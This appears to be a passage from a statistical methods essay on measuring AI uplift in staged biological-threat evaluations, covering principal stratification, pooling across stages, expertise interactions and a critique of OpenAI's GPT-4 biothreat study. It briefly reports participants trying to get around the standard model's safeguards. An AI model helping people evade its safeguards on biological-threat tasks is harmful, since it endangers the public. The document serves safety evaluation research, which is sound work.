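Sociologists had the same problem when they used sequential models to study how students move from one level of education to the next. *Values and limitations of statistical models* concludes that better models alone cannot easily fix it, since every statistical solution needs additional data or assumptions. Buis (2011) uses sensitivity analysis to address it in *The consequences of unobserved heterogeneity in a sequential logit model*. An uplift study could do the same by reporting the stage effects under several plausible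 values of sigma.

A third approach, principal stratification, comes from medicine. A trial might measure patients' quality of life after a year, but patients who have died have no quality of life to measure. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes this from ordinary missing data, where the outcome exists but nobody recorded it. Similarly, someone who never reaches the second stage has no result there, unless researchers supply the inputs for that stage.

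Principal stratification divides people by what would happen to them in each arm. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) describes four groups, which in an uplift study would be:

- people who would reach the stage with or without AI
- people who would reach it only with AI
- people who would reach it only without AI
- people who would not reach it either way

Only the first group, called "always-survivors" in the medical literature, has a result at the later stage in both arms, so the effect in this group is well defined. In the original example, if AI never stops anyone from passing the first stage, the group consists of the 50 strong people and the 10 weak people who would have passed without AI. The effect of AI on them at the second stage is zero, which is correct.

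Nobody can observe which AI users belong to this group. Random assignment is enough to estimate the effect on reaching the stage, but not the effect among always-survivors. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) describes one method that estimates this effect using information about participants and further assumptions, and another that calculates bounds on it.

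The bounds can be wide. In the example, 60 of the 90 AI users at the second stage are always-survivors. If the other 30 all passed, only 8 of the always-survivors (13%) did. If the other 30 all failed, 38 of the always-survivors (63%) passed. The control arm's rate is 53%, so the effect could be from −40 to +10 percentage points.

The same calculation is more informative for the last part of cloning, because similar numbers of people reached the milestone in both arms. Assuming that AI never kept anyone from reaching it, between 45% and 66% of the always-survivors in the AI arm finished the task, compared with 78% of the controls. The extra people who reached the milestone because of AI therefore can't explain the whole difference in the observed rates, but chance still could, because the calculation is based on only 40 people.

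Even a precise estimate for always-survivors could miss what matters for safety, because it excludes people who reach a stage only because of AI. In the example, AI raises the number who complete the chain from 32 to 38, and all six additional people belong to the excluded group.

The always-survivors also change from stage to stage. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) raises this problem for long medical studies, where the group that would survive under either treatment can shift during follow-up. In a chain, the group that would reach the fifth stage in either arm is smaller and probably more capable than the group that would reach the second. Pooling effects across stages would therefore combine effects on different people as well as on different kinds of work.

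A simpler option is to count everyone who doesn't reach a stage as having failed it. Hong and colleagues' main analysis did this for virus production. The comparison is fair because it includes everyone, but it measures progress up to and including that stage, so the result includes uplift from earlier stages.

### Equal odds ratios, unequal importance

If the sequential model gave a correct odds ratio for every stage, the largest would still not necessarily belong to the stage that matters most. When AI multiplies the odds of passing by OR and the pass rate without AI is q, the pass rate itself rises by a factor of

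OR / [1 + (OR − 1) × q]

An odds ratio of 2 raises a 90% pass rate to 94.7% (a factor of 1.05) and a 5% pass rate to 9.5% (a factor of 1.9).

These factors matter because the chance of completing the chain is the product of the conditional pass rates:

completion = q_1 × q_2 × ... × q_K

In each arm, this equation is exact for the observed rates, even if people differ in ability. It does not require success at different stages to be independent, because each rate covers only the people who reached that stage. Multiplying one stage's pass rate by some factor multiplies the completion rate by the same factor, if the other conditional rates stay the same.

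The next table applies an odds ratio of 2 to a chain with pass rates of 90%, 50% and 5%. Without AI, 2.25% of people complete the chain.

| Where AI doubles the odds | Pass rate there | Completion | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy stage | 90% to 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.05 |
| Moderate stage | 50% to 66.7% | 3.0% | 1.33 |
| Hard stage | 5% to 9.5% | 4.3% | 1.90 |
| All three stages | as above | 6.0% | 2.67 |

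The most consequential stage is the one where AI help most increases the chance of completing the whole chain. In this chain it is the hard stage, even though the odds ratio is the same at every stage. Because 90% of people already pass the easy stage, even a perfect AI could raise the chance of completion by only 11% there. An odds ratio of 10 at the easy stage raises that chance no more than an odds ratio of about 1.1 at the hard stage.

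Buis (2017), in *Not All Transitions Are Equal*, gives a general version of this result for education. A variable's effect on the final outcome is a weighted sum of its effects on each transition. A transition gets more weight if more people reach it, if it differentiates more between those people, and if they gain more by passing it.

For completing a chain, the weights take a simple form. The share of people who reach stage k is the product of the earlier pass rates. A small increase in the log odds of passing raises the pass rate by q_k × (1 − q_k) times that increase. Those who pass go on to complete the chain with a probability equal to the product of the later pass rates. Multiplying the three terms gives

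weight of stage k = completion × (1 − q_k)

The weight is proportional to the stage's failure rate. In the chain above, a small gain in log odds at the hard stage therefore counts 9.5 times (0.95/0.10) as much as the same gain at the easy stage. The average effect mu doesn't use these weights, so it can't show how much AI raises the chance of completion.

The product rule also helps to separate the uplift in cell culture from the uplift in virus production, the later stage, in the laboratory trial. Among all participants, the risk ratio for virus production was 1.54. Among those who had succeeded at cell culture, 9 of 42 controls (21%) and 14 of 53 AI users (26%) succeeded at virus production, a ratio of 1.23. The ratio for cell culture was 1.25, and the product of the two is 1.54. On the log scale, about half of the apparent uplift in virus production therefore came from cell culture. The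 split is approximate because the counts are small and the people who succeeded at cell culture may have differed between the arms.

Selection can also hide which stage matters most. In the version of the strong-and-weak example where AI helps everyone at the second stage, AI at either stage alone would raise the number who complete the chain from 32 to 38, so the two stages matter equally. But with AI at both stages, the pass rate at the first rises from 60% to 90%, while the conditional pass rate at the second falls from 53% to 52%. An analyst using those rates would credit the whole benefit to the first stage. To find the mistake, researchers would need to know which participants were strong, or give some participants AI at the second stage only.

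## Participants' skill and levels of expertise

When stages are gated, researchers need to know how skilled the participants are, because AI affects who reaches the later stages. Skill also matters when everyone attempts every stage, because a safety decision is usually about a particular kind of person, such as a novice or a trained specialist, and the same AI may help each kind by a different amount.

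### Ability, benefit and stage

People differ in ability, so some succeed more often than others with or without AI. AI may also help some people more than others, which statisticians call an interaction between AI and expertise. If that difference in benefit varies by stage, there is a three-way interaction between AI, expertise and stage.

The table shows invented odds ratios for each case.

| | Novices, planning | Trained people, planning | Novices, execution | Trained people, execution |
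|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ability differs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI helps novices more | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| The difference varies by stage | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

In the last row, the average odds ratio (on the log scale) is about 2.1 for both groups and both stages. A study that reported only averages would miss the differences.

Whether AI access and expertise interact also depends on the scale. If AI doubles both groups' odds of success at a stage where 20% of novices and 50% of trained people succeed without it, the success rate rises to 33% for novices and 67% for trained people. Trained people gain more percentage points (17 against 13), but novices have the higher risk ratio (1.67 against 1.33), and the odds ratio is 2 for both.

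Differences in ability can be larger than the effect of AI. RAND's exercise on attack planning included an additional team with a lot of experience with language models. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that this team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. According to Walsh, RAND concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to AI. The comparison includes only one such team, which RAND did not choose at random.

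It is harder to predict who benefits most from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They expect specialists to gain mainly speed and breadth. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when an AI is wrong. But novices also have more to learn, so good advice could help them more.

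### A model with stages and levels

Let e stand for a participant's level of expertise. The logistic model becomes

log[p_ik / (1 − p_ik)] = alpha_ke + theta_ke × AI_i + ability_i

theta_ke = mu + a_k + b_e + c_ke

The baseline alpha_ke allows trained people to do better without AI. The participant effect, written here as ability_i, covers the remaining differences between people at the same level. The second line describes the effect of AI:

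- mu is the average effect over all stages and levels
- a_k is how far stage k differs from that average
- b_e is how far expertise level e differs from it
- c_ke is whatever is particular to that level at that stage

The model partially pools the stage terms and the combined terms:

a_k ~ Normal(0, tau²)

c_ke ~ Normal(0, omega²)

Omega measures how much the gap between expertise levels varies from stage to stage. If omega is zero, the gap is the same at every stage.

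With five stages and two levels, there are ten effects to estimate. The estimate for novices at one stage draws on trained people at the same stage, through a_k, and on novices at the other stages, through b_e. To see how much, suppose the ten separate estimates have independent errors with the same standard error s. The model then pools each stage's average over the two levels, and separately pools the gap between the levels. The weight on the overall average is

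s² / (s² + 2 × tau² + omega²)

and the weight on the typical gap is

s² / (s² + omega²)

With about 37 people per arm at each skill level, a 20% baseline and a true odds ratio of 2, the standard error of each level's log odds ratio, s, is roughly 0.54. If tau is 0.4 and omega is 0.2, the other stages contribute 45% of the estimate of a stage's average effect, but 88% of the estimate of the gap between trained people and novices. If the typical gap is zero and the observed odds ratio at one stage is four times as high for trained people as for novices, pooling reduces that to 1.2 times. Setting omega this low therefore almost rules out a large three-way interaction between AI access, skill and stage before the study begins.

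### Why two levels can't show a spread

Two levels of expertise provide only one difference, and many different standard deviations could have produced it. This is a reason not to pool the levels too, by giving b_e a normal distribution with its own standard deviation.

Even if a study perfectly measured the difference in effect between two levels of expertise, the 95% interval for the spread across levels would run from 0.45 to 32 times the standard deviation of the two effects. For three stages, the equivalent interval was 0.5 to 6.3 times. If one level's odds ratio is twice the other's, the interval would run from 0.22 to 16 on the log odds scale. At a spread of 16, odds ratios would routinely differ by factors of millions, so any sensible estimate of the spread would come from the prior.

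A simpler approach is to treat expertise as a predictor, with a single parameter, beta, for the gap between the two levels. The model adds half of beta to the effect for one level and subtracts half from the effect for the other. The analyst can then put a prior directly on the gap. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a 95% chance that neither level's odds ratio is more than 2.7 times the other's. This prior also pulls the two levels together, but in a way a specialist can easily check.

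A continuous measure of skill, such as a test score from before the trial, is often better than two categories. If scores are normally distributed and the benefit of AI is linear in skill, splitting people at the median loses about 36% of the information about how the benefit changes with skill.

### How many people an interaction needs

An interaction is much harder to detect than an average effect. Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) derives the 16 by multiplying two factors of four.

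Suppose N people are divided equally between two arms, and each arm is half novices and half trained people. If individual outcomes have standard deviation sigma, the standard error of the average effect is

√[sigma²/(N/2) + sigma²/(N/2)] = 2 × sigma/√N

The interaction is the effect in one group minus the effect in the other. It involves four averages, each from N/4 people, so its standard error is

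√[4 × sigma²/(N/4)] = 4 × sigma/√N

Twice the standard error means four times as many people for the same precision. The other factor of four comes from assuming that the interaction is half as large as the average effect, which means it needs to be estimated twice as precisely. In general,

people needed for the interaction / people needed for the average effect = 4 × (average effect / interaction)²

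The assumption about size matters a great deal, as Gelman shows in a follow-up post with the same title (2023).

| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Average effect | Interaction | People needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | same number |

Readers of the original post questioned why an interaction should be half the size of the average effect, and Gelman replied that half is a starting point and depends on the application. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types of interaction by whether the effect shrinks, disappears or reverses in the second group and by how large the effects are. An AI that helps only novices would be the easy case in the last row.

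The rule also depends on what "average effect" means. If an analyst codes novices as 0 and trained people as 1, standard software reports the effect for novices as the main effect. That effect has a larger standard error than the average across both groups, so the interaction looks less imprecise by comparison.

An uplift study needs far more participants to detect a difference in uplift between two levels of expertise than to detect the average uplift. For one stage with a 50% baseline and an average odds ratio of 2, a study needs about 140 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. If the odds ratio is 2.4 for one level of expertise and 1.7 for the other, the study needs about 2,200 people per arm to have the same chance of detecting that difference.

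With only 140 per arm, the chance of detecting the interaction is about 10%. Gelman points out that a significant result would also be misleading, because significant estimates would on average be more than three times the true value. He concludes that researchers should expect to remain uncertain about interactions, not that they should ignore them. The factor of 16 applies to classical tests. A multilevel model with a prior on the gap can give a more stable estimate, but that stability comes from the prior, and the data still provide little information about the gap.

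### Several results from one person

When each person attempts five stages instead of one, there are five times as many results but less than five times as much information, because a capable person tends to do well at several stages.

Suppose the errors in any two stage estimates have correlation r. Compared with K independent estimates, the variance of their average is larger by a factor of

1 + (K − 1) × r

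With five stages and a correlation of 0.3 between a person's results, the variance of the average effect is 2.2 times what it would be if the results were independent. An analyst who treats 750 results from 150 people as independent will therefore report intervals about a third too narrow. Each person's five results contain as much information about the average effect as 2.3 independent ones, and adding stages can't raise that number above 3.3. The same applies to the average gap between levels of expertise, because a person's expertise also stays the same across stages.

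Ignoring repeated measures overstates the evidence about average uplift and understates the evidence that stages differ. The same people attempted both stages, so much of the luck in who joined each arm cancels out when the stages are compared. With a correlation of 0.3 between stages, the standard error of the difference is about 16% smaller than the formula for independent samples gives. Including a participant effect in the model corrects both errors if it describes ability well.

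Adding a participant effect also changes the meaning of the odds ratio. Suppose that, without AI, half the participants have an 80% chance of success and the other half have a 20% chance, and that AI multiplies everyone's odds by 4.

| | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong participants | 80% | 94% | 4 |
| Weak participants | 20% | 50% | 4 |
| Everyone | 50% | 72% | 2.6 |

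The odds ratio is 4 for every person but 2.6 for the whole population. The two differ because odds ratios do not average the way success rates do. Confounding is not the cause, since random assignment worked perfectly. A model with a participant effect estimates the odds ratio of 4, which is conditional on ability, while comparing the two arms' success rates gives 2.6.

If ability follows a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma on the log odds scale, a good approximation is

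population log odds ratio = conditional log odds ratio / √(1 + 0.35 × sigma²)

If participant effects have a sigma of 2, a conditional odds ratio of 4 corresponds to a population odds ratio of about 2.4. The difference between these figures is not evidence that one model estimated more uplift. For a safety decision, the most useful result is the success rate in each arm, averaged over people of different abilities, which researchers can calculate from a model with participant effects.

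The same arithmetic can create a false interaction between AI and expertise. If novices vary more in ability than trained people, with sigmas of 2 and 1, a conditional odds ratio of 4 in both groups becomes a marginal odds ratio of about 2.4 for novices and 3.3 for trained people. AI would seem to help trained people more, although it multiplies each person's odds by the same amount.

### The GPT-4 study of experts and students

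The best-known early study to compare levels of expertise is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Its participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, so each of the four conditions had 25 people.

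Participants each did five written tasks in random order, one for each stage: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different process, so nobody could join the answers into a single plan. Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which had AI help. The other two measures were how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

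| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that did not refuse | Standard version |
| Average gain in accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Average gain in completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |
| Used language models daily before the study | Very few | About half |

GPT-4 improved the accuracy score on almost every task for both students and experts. On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts without it. Innovation scores were low throughout, and participants with GPT-4 were no faster. OpenAI also counted people who scored at least 8 for accuracy, and found more of them among participants with GPT-4 on nearly all tasks. On formulation, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of 25 without it. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction.

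The design can't show whether AI helps experts more than students, because the experts used the research version of the model and the students used the standard version. b_e therefore contains the effects of both expertise and version, and no statistical model can separate them. Students spent some of their time trying to get around the standard version's safeguards. A text search found refusals in about 10% of students' conversations and 1% of experts'. OpenAI also noticed that the research version gave longer lists and more figures, so the two versions differed in more than refusals. To separate expertise from version, OpenAI would have had to give both versions to some people at each level, but for security reasons it restricted the research version to vetted experts under in-person supervision.

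The scoring could also have widened the gap. A participant who missed an early step of a task got no accuracy points for more advanced steps in that part of the answer. Walsh notes that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. If students missed early steps more often, any help GPT-4 gave them with later steps would not have counted.

Random assignment within each group makes 0.88 a fair estimate of the gain for experts using the research version, and 0.25 a fair estimate for students using the standard version. OpenAI advised against comparing the groups because the students were older and more experienced than it had intended.

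### Fifty tests or one

OpenAI ran 50 one-sided t-tests, one for each combination of measure, task and group, and applied a Bonferroni correction. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued that the correction was inappropriate because it guards against searching through many unrelated comparisons, and this study had one obvious question, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate. He wanted a single test on all the accuracy scores together. Marcus also complained that OpenAI had not said which test it used, but OpenAI names the test in its appendix.

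He is right that a single question chosen in advance needs no correction. But the study had five measures and two groups, and OpenAI's account doesn't show that it chose total accuracy as the main outcome beforehand. Choosing it after seeing the results would bring back the problem the correction addresses. OpenAI partly shared his concern, noting that standard methods are designed to limit false alarms, while missing a real risk may be much worse.

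The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the five results were not independent. Marcus also overlooked this in another argument. On every task, more experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 than without it, and he compared this to getting tails on five coin flips, which has a probability of 1 in 32. If GPT-4 had no effect and the five differences had a correlation of 0.2, the chance of all five favouring it would be about 1 in 13. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be 1 in 6.

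The footnote also gives a rough idea of how uncertain the gap between experts and students is. Suppose it refers to the experts' gain of 0.88, and that this gain passed a one-sided 5% test but would have failed one corrected for 50 comparisons. The gain's standard error was then between about 0.28 and 0.54. If the students' scores were equally noisy, the gap of 0.63 was only 0.8 to 1.6 standard errors from zero. Even if the model versions had been the same, the study would have provided little evidence of an interaction.

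A multilevel model can address both OpenAI's question about each stage and Marcus's question about the average. In the invented data below, the average gain across five stages is 0.88 points. Each stage's estimate has a standard error of 0.7 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.3. The pooled columns assume a between-stage spread of 0.3 points.

| Stage | Gain, no pooling | Probability that AI helps | Gain, partial pooling | Probability that AI helps |
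|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 72% | 0.78 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 84% | 0.84 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.88 | 95% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 94% | 0.93 | 96% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 97% | 0.97 | 97% |

No stage passes a test corrected for five comparisons, which requires an estimate 2.3 standard errors from zero. The average over the five stages is 1.9 standard errors from zero, which passes an uncorrected one-sided test. The data therefore reproduce the disagreement between OpenAI and Marcus. The multilevel model gives a 97% probability that the average effect is positive. It also estimates the effect at each stage and shows that the stages differ little beyond what chance would produce.

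As discussed earlier, shrinkage addresses the problem of multiple comparisons, which the Bonferroni correction was meant to solve. But the first stage's probability rises from 72% to 93% almost entirely because of the other stages. With the model, readers could see the reasoning and vary the assumed spread. The model would not settle whether GPT-4 helped at the first stage, and it could not remove the confounding between expertise and version.

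### Experience in the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues looked for interactions between AI and participants' characteristics only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. For each characteristic, they estimated the factor by which the odds ratio for AI changed when that characteristic increased by one standard deviation. A factor below 1 means that AI helped less as the characteristic increased.

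| Characteristic | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 |
| Prior experience with language models | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 |

None of these is statistically significant, and Hong and colleagues report finding no subgroup with a substantially different effect. That is accurate, but the intervals are compatible with large differences.

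If the cell culture odds ratio of 1.79 is the effect for someone with average biology experience, the estimate of 0.68 implies an odds ratio of 2.6 for someone one standard deviation less experienced and 1.2 for someone one standard deviation more experienced. At the lower end of the interval, these odds ratios would be 5.3 and 0.6, so AI would greatly help the less experienced person and hinder the more experienced one. At the upper end, they would be 1.3 and 2.4, so the more experienced person would benefit more. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the odds ratio changed by a factor of about 2.7 per standard deviation.

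The range of experience was also narrow. On a survey scored from 0 to 30, participants averaged about 5, with a standard deviation of nearly 5. A score of 23 is about four standard deviations above that average, so extending the estimate to someone with that score would mean raising 0.68 to the fourth power, which gives 0.21, with an interval from 0.01 to 3.4. The trial therefore provides essentially no information about how much AI would help trained biologists.

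Reasoning ability predicted success in general. Each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture (95% interval 1.2 to 2.9). The participants clearly differed in ability, but the trial could not show whether AI helped some more than others. Researchers gave the reasoning test at the end of the study and only 127 people took it, so the result mostly excludes people who left early.

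A multilevel model could use all five tasks by giving each one its own interaction between AI and experience and partially pooling those interactions. Most of the extra information would come from pipetting, because few people succeeded at the other three tasks. Pooling would also require assuming that experience changes the benefit of AI in similar ways across tasks.

### Models from education research

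Education researchers have developed the existing models most similar to these. A teaching programme may help pupils with some test questions more than others, in much the same way that AI may help participants with some attack-chain stages more than others.

*Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix, 2023) studied a reading programme using test results from about 8,000 third-grade pupils. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the model showed effects on individual questions.

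*Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to 24 antidepressant trials with 5,313 patients and a 17-symptom scale. Its basic model for a yes-or-no outcome has a participant effect, a difficulty for each item, an average treatment effect and a deviation from that average for each item. These correspond to ability_i, alpha_k, mu and a_k. The treatment reduced depression on average, but the standard deviation of its effects across symptoms, the equivalent of tau, was nearly as large as the average effect. Much of that variation came from larger effects on six symptoms that researchers already treated as a separate subscale.

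In simulations, Gilbert and colleagues found that assuming the same effect on every item could make standard errors up to 50% too small. Letting the effect vary by item gives larger standard errors, which reflect the chance that other items would have given a different average. These are appropriate for generalising an uplift study's results to untested stages, but unnecessary for conclusions about only the stages tested.

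If a treatment works better on easy items than on hard ones, or the reverse, total scores can suggest that it helps some people more than others, even when its effect on each item is the same for everyone. *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* (2024) gives the example of remedial lessons aimed at weak pupils, which can produce the same pattern in total scores as lessons in basic skills for all pupils.

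Suppose weak participants pass an easy stage 50% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, while strong participants pass them 95% and 50% of the time. AI multiplies everyone's odds of passing by 4, but only at one stage. The table shows the average number of stages passed.

| Where AI helps | Weak participants | Strong participants |
|---|---|---|
| Easy stage | 0.55 to 0.85 | 1.45 to 1.49 |
| Hard stage | 0.55 to 0.67 | 1.45 to 1.75 |

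The totals suggest that AI helps weaker participants most in the first row and stronger participants most in the second. The gains are real, but which group gains more depends on which stage AI helps with, and could reverse in a study with different stages. This is another possible explanation for the gap between experts and students in OpenAI's study, since help with the harder parts of the tasks would have raised experts' scores more. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart using each person's results at each stage, but not from total scores alone.

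*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) tests one of these models, which assumes the treatment raises everyone's underlying ability by the same amount. In its simulation, individual effects varied around an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's estimates of the average were substantially biased. An uplift model that uses the same ability distribution in both arms makes a similar assumption. Analysts can't observe how much AI helped someone who was in only one arm, but if the benefit varies unpredictably, abilities in the AI arm will be more spread out. They can allow for this by estimating a separate sigma for each arm.

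The small number of stages is a more basic limitation. Gilbert and colleagues had data on 17 symptoms from thousands of patients, so they could estimate how much the effects varied and whether a known grouping explained the variation. An uplift study with five stages and 150 people can use the same equations, but its estimates of tau, omega and the gap between levels of expertise will depend heavily on the priors.

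## Whether pooling hides the stage that matters most

Partial pooling could be dangerous if AI helps a great deal at one stage and very little at the others, because it would lower the one estimate that matters most. The argument against pooling runs as follows:

1. AI may help greatly at one stage of a project and hardly at all elsewhere.
2. A normal multilevel model moves that stage's estimate toward the average of all the stages.
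3. With few stages, the prior on tau largely decides how far the estimate moves.
4. Safety decisions depend on the largest effect, or on how large it could plausibly be.
5. A report of pooled estimates can therefore understate the danger.

People who favour pooling have an answer to each of these premises, and the answers are easier to judge with numbers.

### Five stages, one large effect

Suppose a study has five stages, each with a standard error of 0.45 and independent errors. The observed log odds ratio is 0 at four stages and 1.4 at the fifth (an odds ratio of 4.1). The five estimates have an average of 0.28 and a variance of 0.392. Chance accounts for 0.45² = 0.2025 of that variance, so the moment estimate of tau is √(0.392 − 0.2025) = 0.44. Pooling then gives the average a weight of 0.2025/0.392 = 0.52, which lowers the fifth stage's log odds ratio from 1.4 to 0.82 (an odds ratio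 of 2.3).

The next table shows the result for other values of tau. The intervals allow for uncertainty about mu but not about tau.

| tau | Odds ratio at the fifth stage | 95% interval | Probability that it exceeds 3 | Odds ratio at the other stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 4.1 | 1.7 to 9.8 | 75% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.5 to 7.6 | 61% | 1.05 |
| 0.44 | 2.3 | 1.2 to 4.5 | 21% | 1.16 |
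| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.96 to 2.6 | 1% | 1.26 |

Every row uses the same data, but an evaluator who restricts an AI model when the odds ratio probably exceeds 3 would restrict it under the first two rows and not under the last two.

A full Bayesian analysis would average over tau, but the five estimates provide little information about it. Under a half-normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for tau runs from 0.03 to 1.4. The fifth stage's odds ratio is again about 2.3, with a wider interval of 1.04 to 6.0 and a 28% probability of exceeding 3. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.1, the odds ratio falls to 1.4.

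Specialists could avoid such a tight prior by choosing a sensible one before the trial, which would prevent the worst results. But they could reasonably disagree about whether tau is nearer 0.2 or 1, and in this study, whether the evaluator acts would depend on which they chose.

### Does AI ever help at just one stage?

One can reasonably argue that pooling doesn't hide the stage that matters most, because the same people use the same AI throughout, and an AI that is good at explaining and planning should be of some use at every stage. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the effects on the five tasks varied less than chance alone would typically produce. But those tasks were all hands-on, and among the computer-based tasks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the odds ratios ranged from 0.8 to 17.5, although the highest was based on about 15 people.

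Treatments that act on a shared mechanism can still produce different results. Some cancer drugs, for example, target one genetic fault that occurs in tumours in different organs. In the MyPathway trial, patients whose tumours had the same abnormality in the HER2 gene received the same two drugs, but the response rate differed greatly by tumour type. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) cites this trial and adds that often only some of the tumour types in a study respond at all.

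An analyst can't rule out that AI uplift is concentrated in one stage just because every participant used the same AI, though none of this shows that uplift is usually concentrated that way.

### Smaller total error, larger error at one stage

The usual defence of shrinkage is that it reduces the total error over all the stages. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) traces the history of this result from Charles Stein's work in the 1950s. In the five-stage example, shrinkage does reduce the total error, but it doesn't improve the estimate for the fifth stage. Suppose the true effects equal the observed ones and the analyst repeats the study many times, always using a tau of 0.44.

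| | Expected squared error, no pooling | Expected squared error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage with no effect | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fifth stage | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Total | 1.01 | 0.81 |

Pooling reduces the estimated total by 20% and doubles the error at the fifth stage, the only one where AI has an effect. The pooled 95% interval for that stage would contain the true effect in only 64% of the repeated studies and would be too low in the rest. At the other stages, the interval would contain the true effect 97% of the time.

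Another defence is that the model estimates tau from the data, so a stage with an unusually large effect should raise tau and thereby protect itself. This works only for very large effects. If four stages show exactly zero, the fifth shows y, and the analyst uses the moment estimate of tau, the pooled estimate for the fifth stage simplifies to

y − 4s²/y

as long as y is greater than s × √5. Below that point, the estimate of tau is zero and every stage receives the average. With a standard error of 0.45, the results are:

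| Observed odds ratio at the fifth stage | Pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 7.4 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 15 |

Pooling barely changes an odds ratio of 20 for a single stage, but it pulls one of 2.7 so close to the average that the stage no longer stands out, even though 2.7 would be statistically significant in a separate analysis of that stage.

Adding stages where AI has no effect can lower the estimate for the stage that matters even further. If the study had ten stages and nine of them showed nothing, the moment estimate of tau would be zero even if the tenth had the same observed odds ratio of 4.1. The pooled odds ratio for that stage would fall from 2.3 to 1.15, or to about 1.5 if the analyst averaged over tau under the wider half-normal prior. This is the right inference if stage effects follow a normal distribution, because nine effects close to zero make a very large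 tenth effect less plausible. But researchers could also lower the estimate for a dangerous stage, without collecting any new data on it, by adding stages where AI is useless or by splitting one of those useless stages into several.

The standard check for differences between stages might not catch the problem either. In the five-stage example, the heterogeneity statistic Q is 7.7 (P = 0.10). Q adds up the deviations of all the stages, so it is not very sensitive to a single outlier. An analyst who pools whenever this test is not significant would pool here.

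### When the largest estimate is luck

The best argument for pooling comes from the opposite case, in which AI helps at none of the five stages. The largest of the five estimates would still average 1.16 standard errors above zero, which is a log odds ratio of 0.52, or an odds ratio of 1.7. About 12% of such studies would find a significant increase at one or more stages. A developer who took each stage's result at face value might delay a harmless model or focus safeguards on the wrong stage.

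Berry Consultants' *some intuition behind hierarchical modeling* gives an example of four groups of 20 patients in which 3, 4, 5 and 6 patients respond. The firm argues that the highest rate, 30%, is probably an overestimate. The US FDA likewise describes some subgroup results as "random highs" or "random lows", and says that hierarchical models can address both.

Pooling works well when all five true effects are zero. The moment estimate of tau is then also zero in 59% of studies, and in those studies all the stages get the same estimate, usually close to no effect. Even if the analyst fixes tau at 0.44, pooling typically lowers the largest estimated odds ratio from 1.7 to 1.3.

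If AI helped at none of the five stages, about one study in 15 would still find an odds ratio of at least 2.7 at one or more stages, and about one in 200 would find an odds ratio of at least 4.1. Luck is therefore a fair explanation for a result of 2.7, and pooling is justified in reducing it. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for 4.1, but the normal model still reduces that result to 2.3 because it assumes in advance that one large effect among several small ones is unlikely.

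The argument from selection does not apply if specialists wrote down before the trial that AI would help most at the fifth stage, because nobody then chose that stage for its high result. Their prediction would also mean the five stages were not exchangeable, so the analyst should have included it in the model.

### What a safety decision depends on

The argument against pooling assumes that decisions depend on the largest effect. Under Gupta and colleagues' proposed rule, for example, a sufficiently large and significant gain at one stage can establish material uplift for a whole study. One objection is that the danger lies in completing the whole chain, and that the largest odds ratio could belong to an easy stage where it makes little difference.

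That objection is sound, but it often strengthens the case against pooling. The most consequential stage is often a hard one, and hard stages tend to have the largest standard errors, so the model moves their estimates furthest toward the average. In the five-stage example, suppose that 5% of people pass the fifth stage without AI and 80% pass each of the others. The unpooled odds ratios imply that AI multiplies the chance of completing the chain by 3.5. With a tau of 0.44, the pooled odds ratios imply a factor of 2.4, part of which comes from small gains at four stages where the data show none.

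A cautious reader who checks the upper limit of the pooled interval would still see the danger if tau is large enough for the interval to contain the raw estimate. The interval extends to 4.5 and contains the raw estimate when tau is 0.44, but it stops at 2.6, below the raw estimate, when tau is 0.2.

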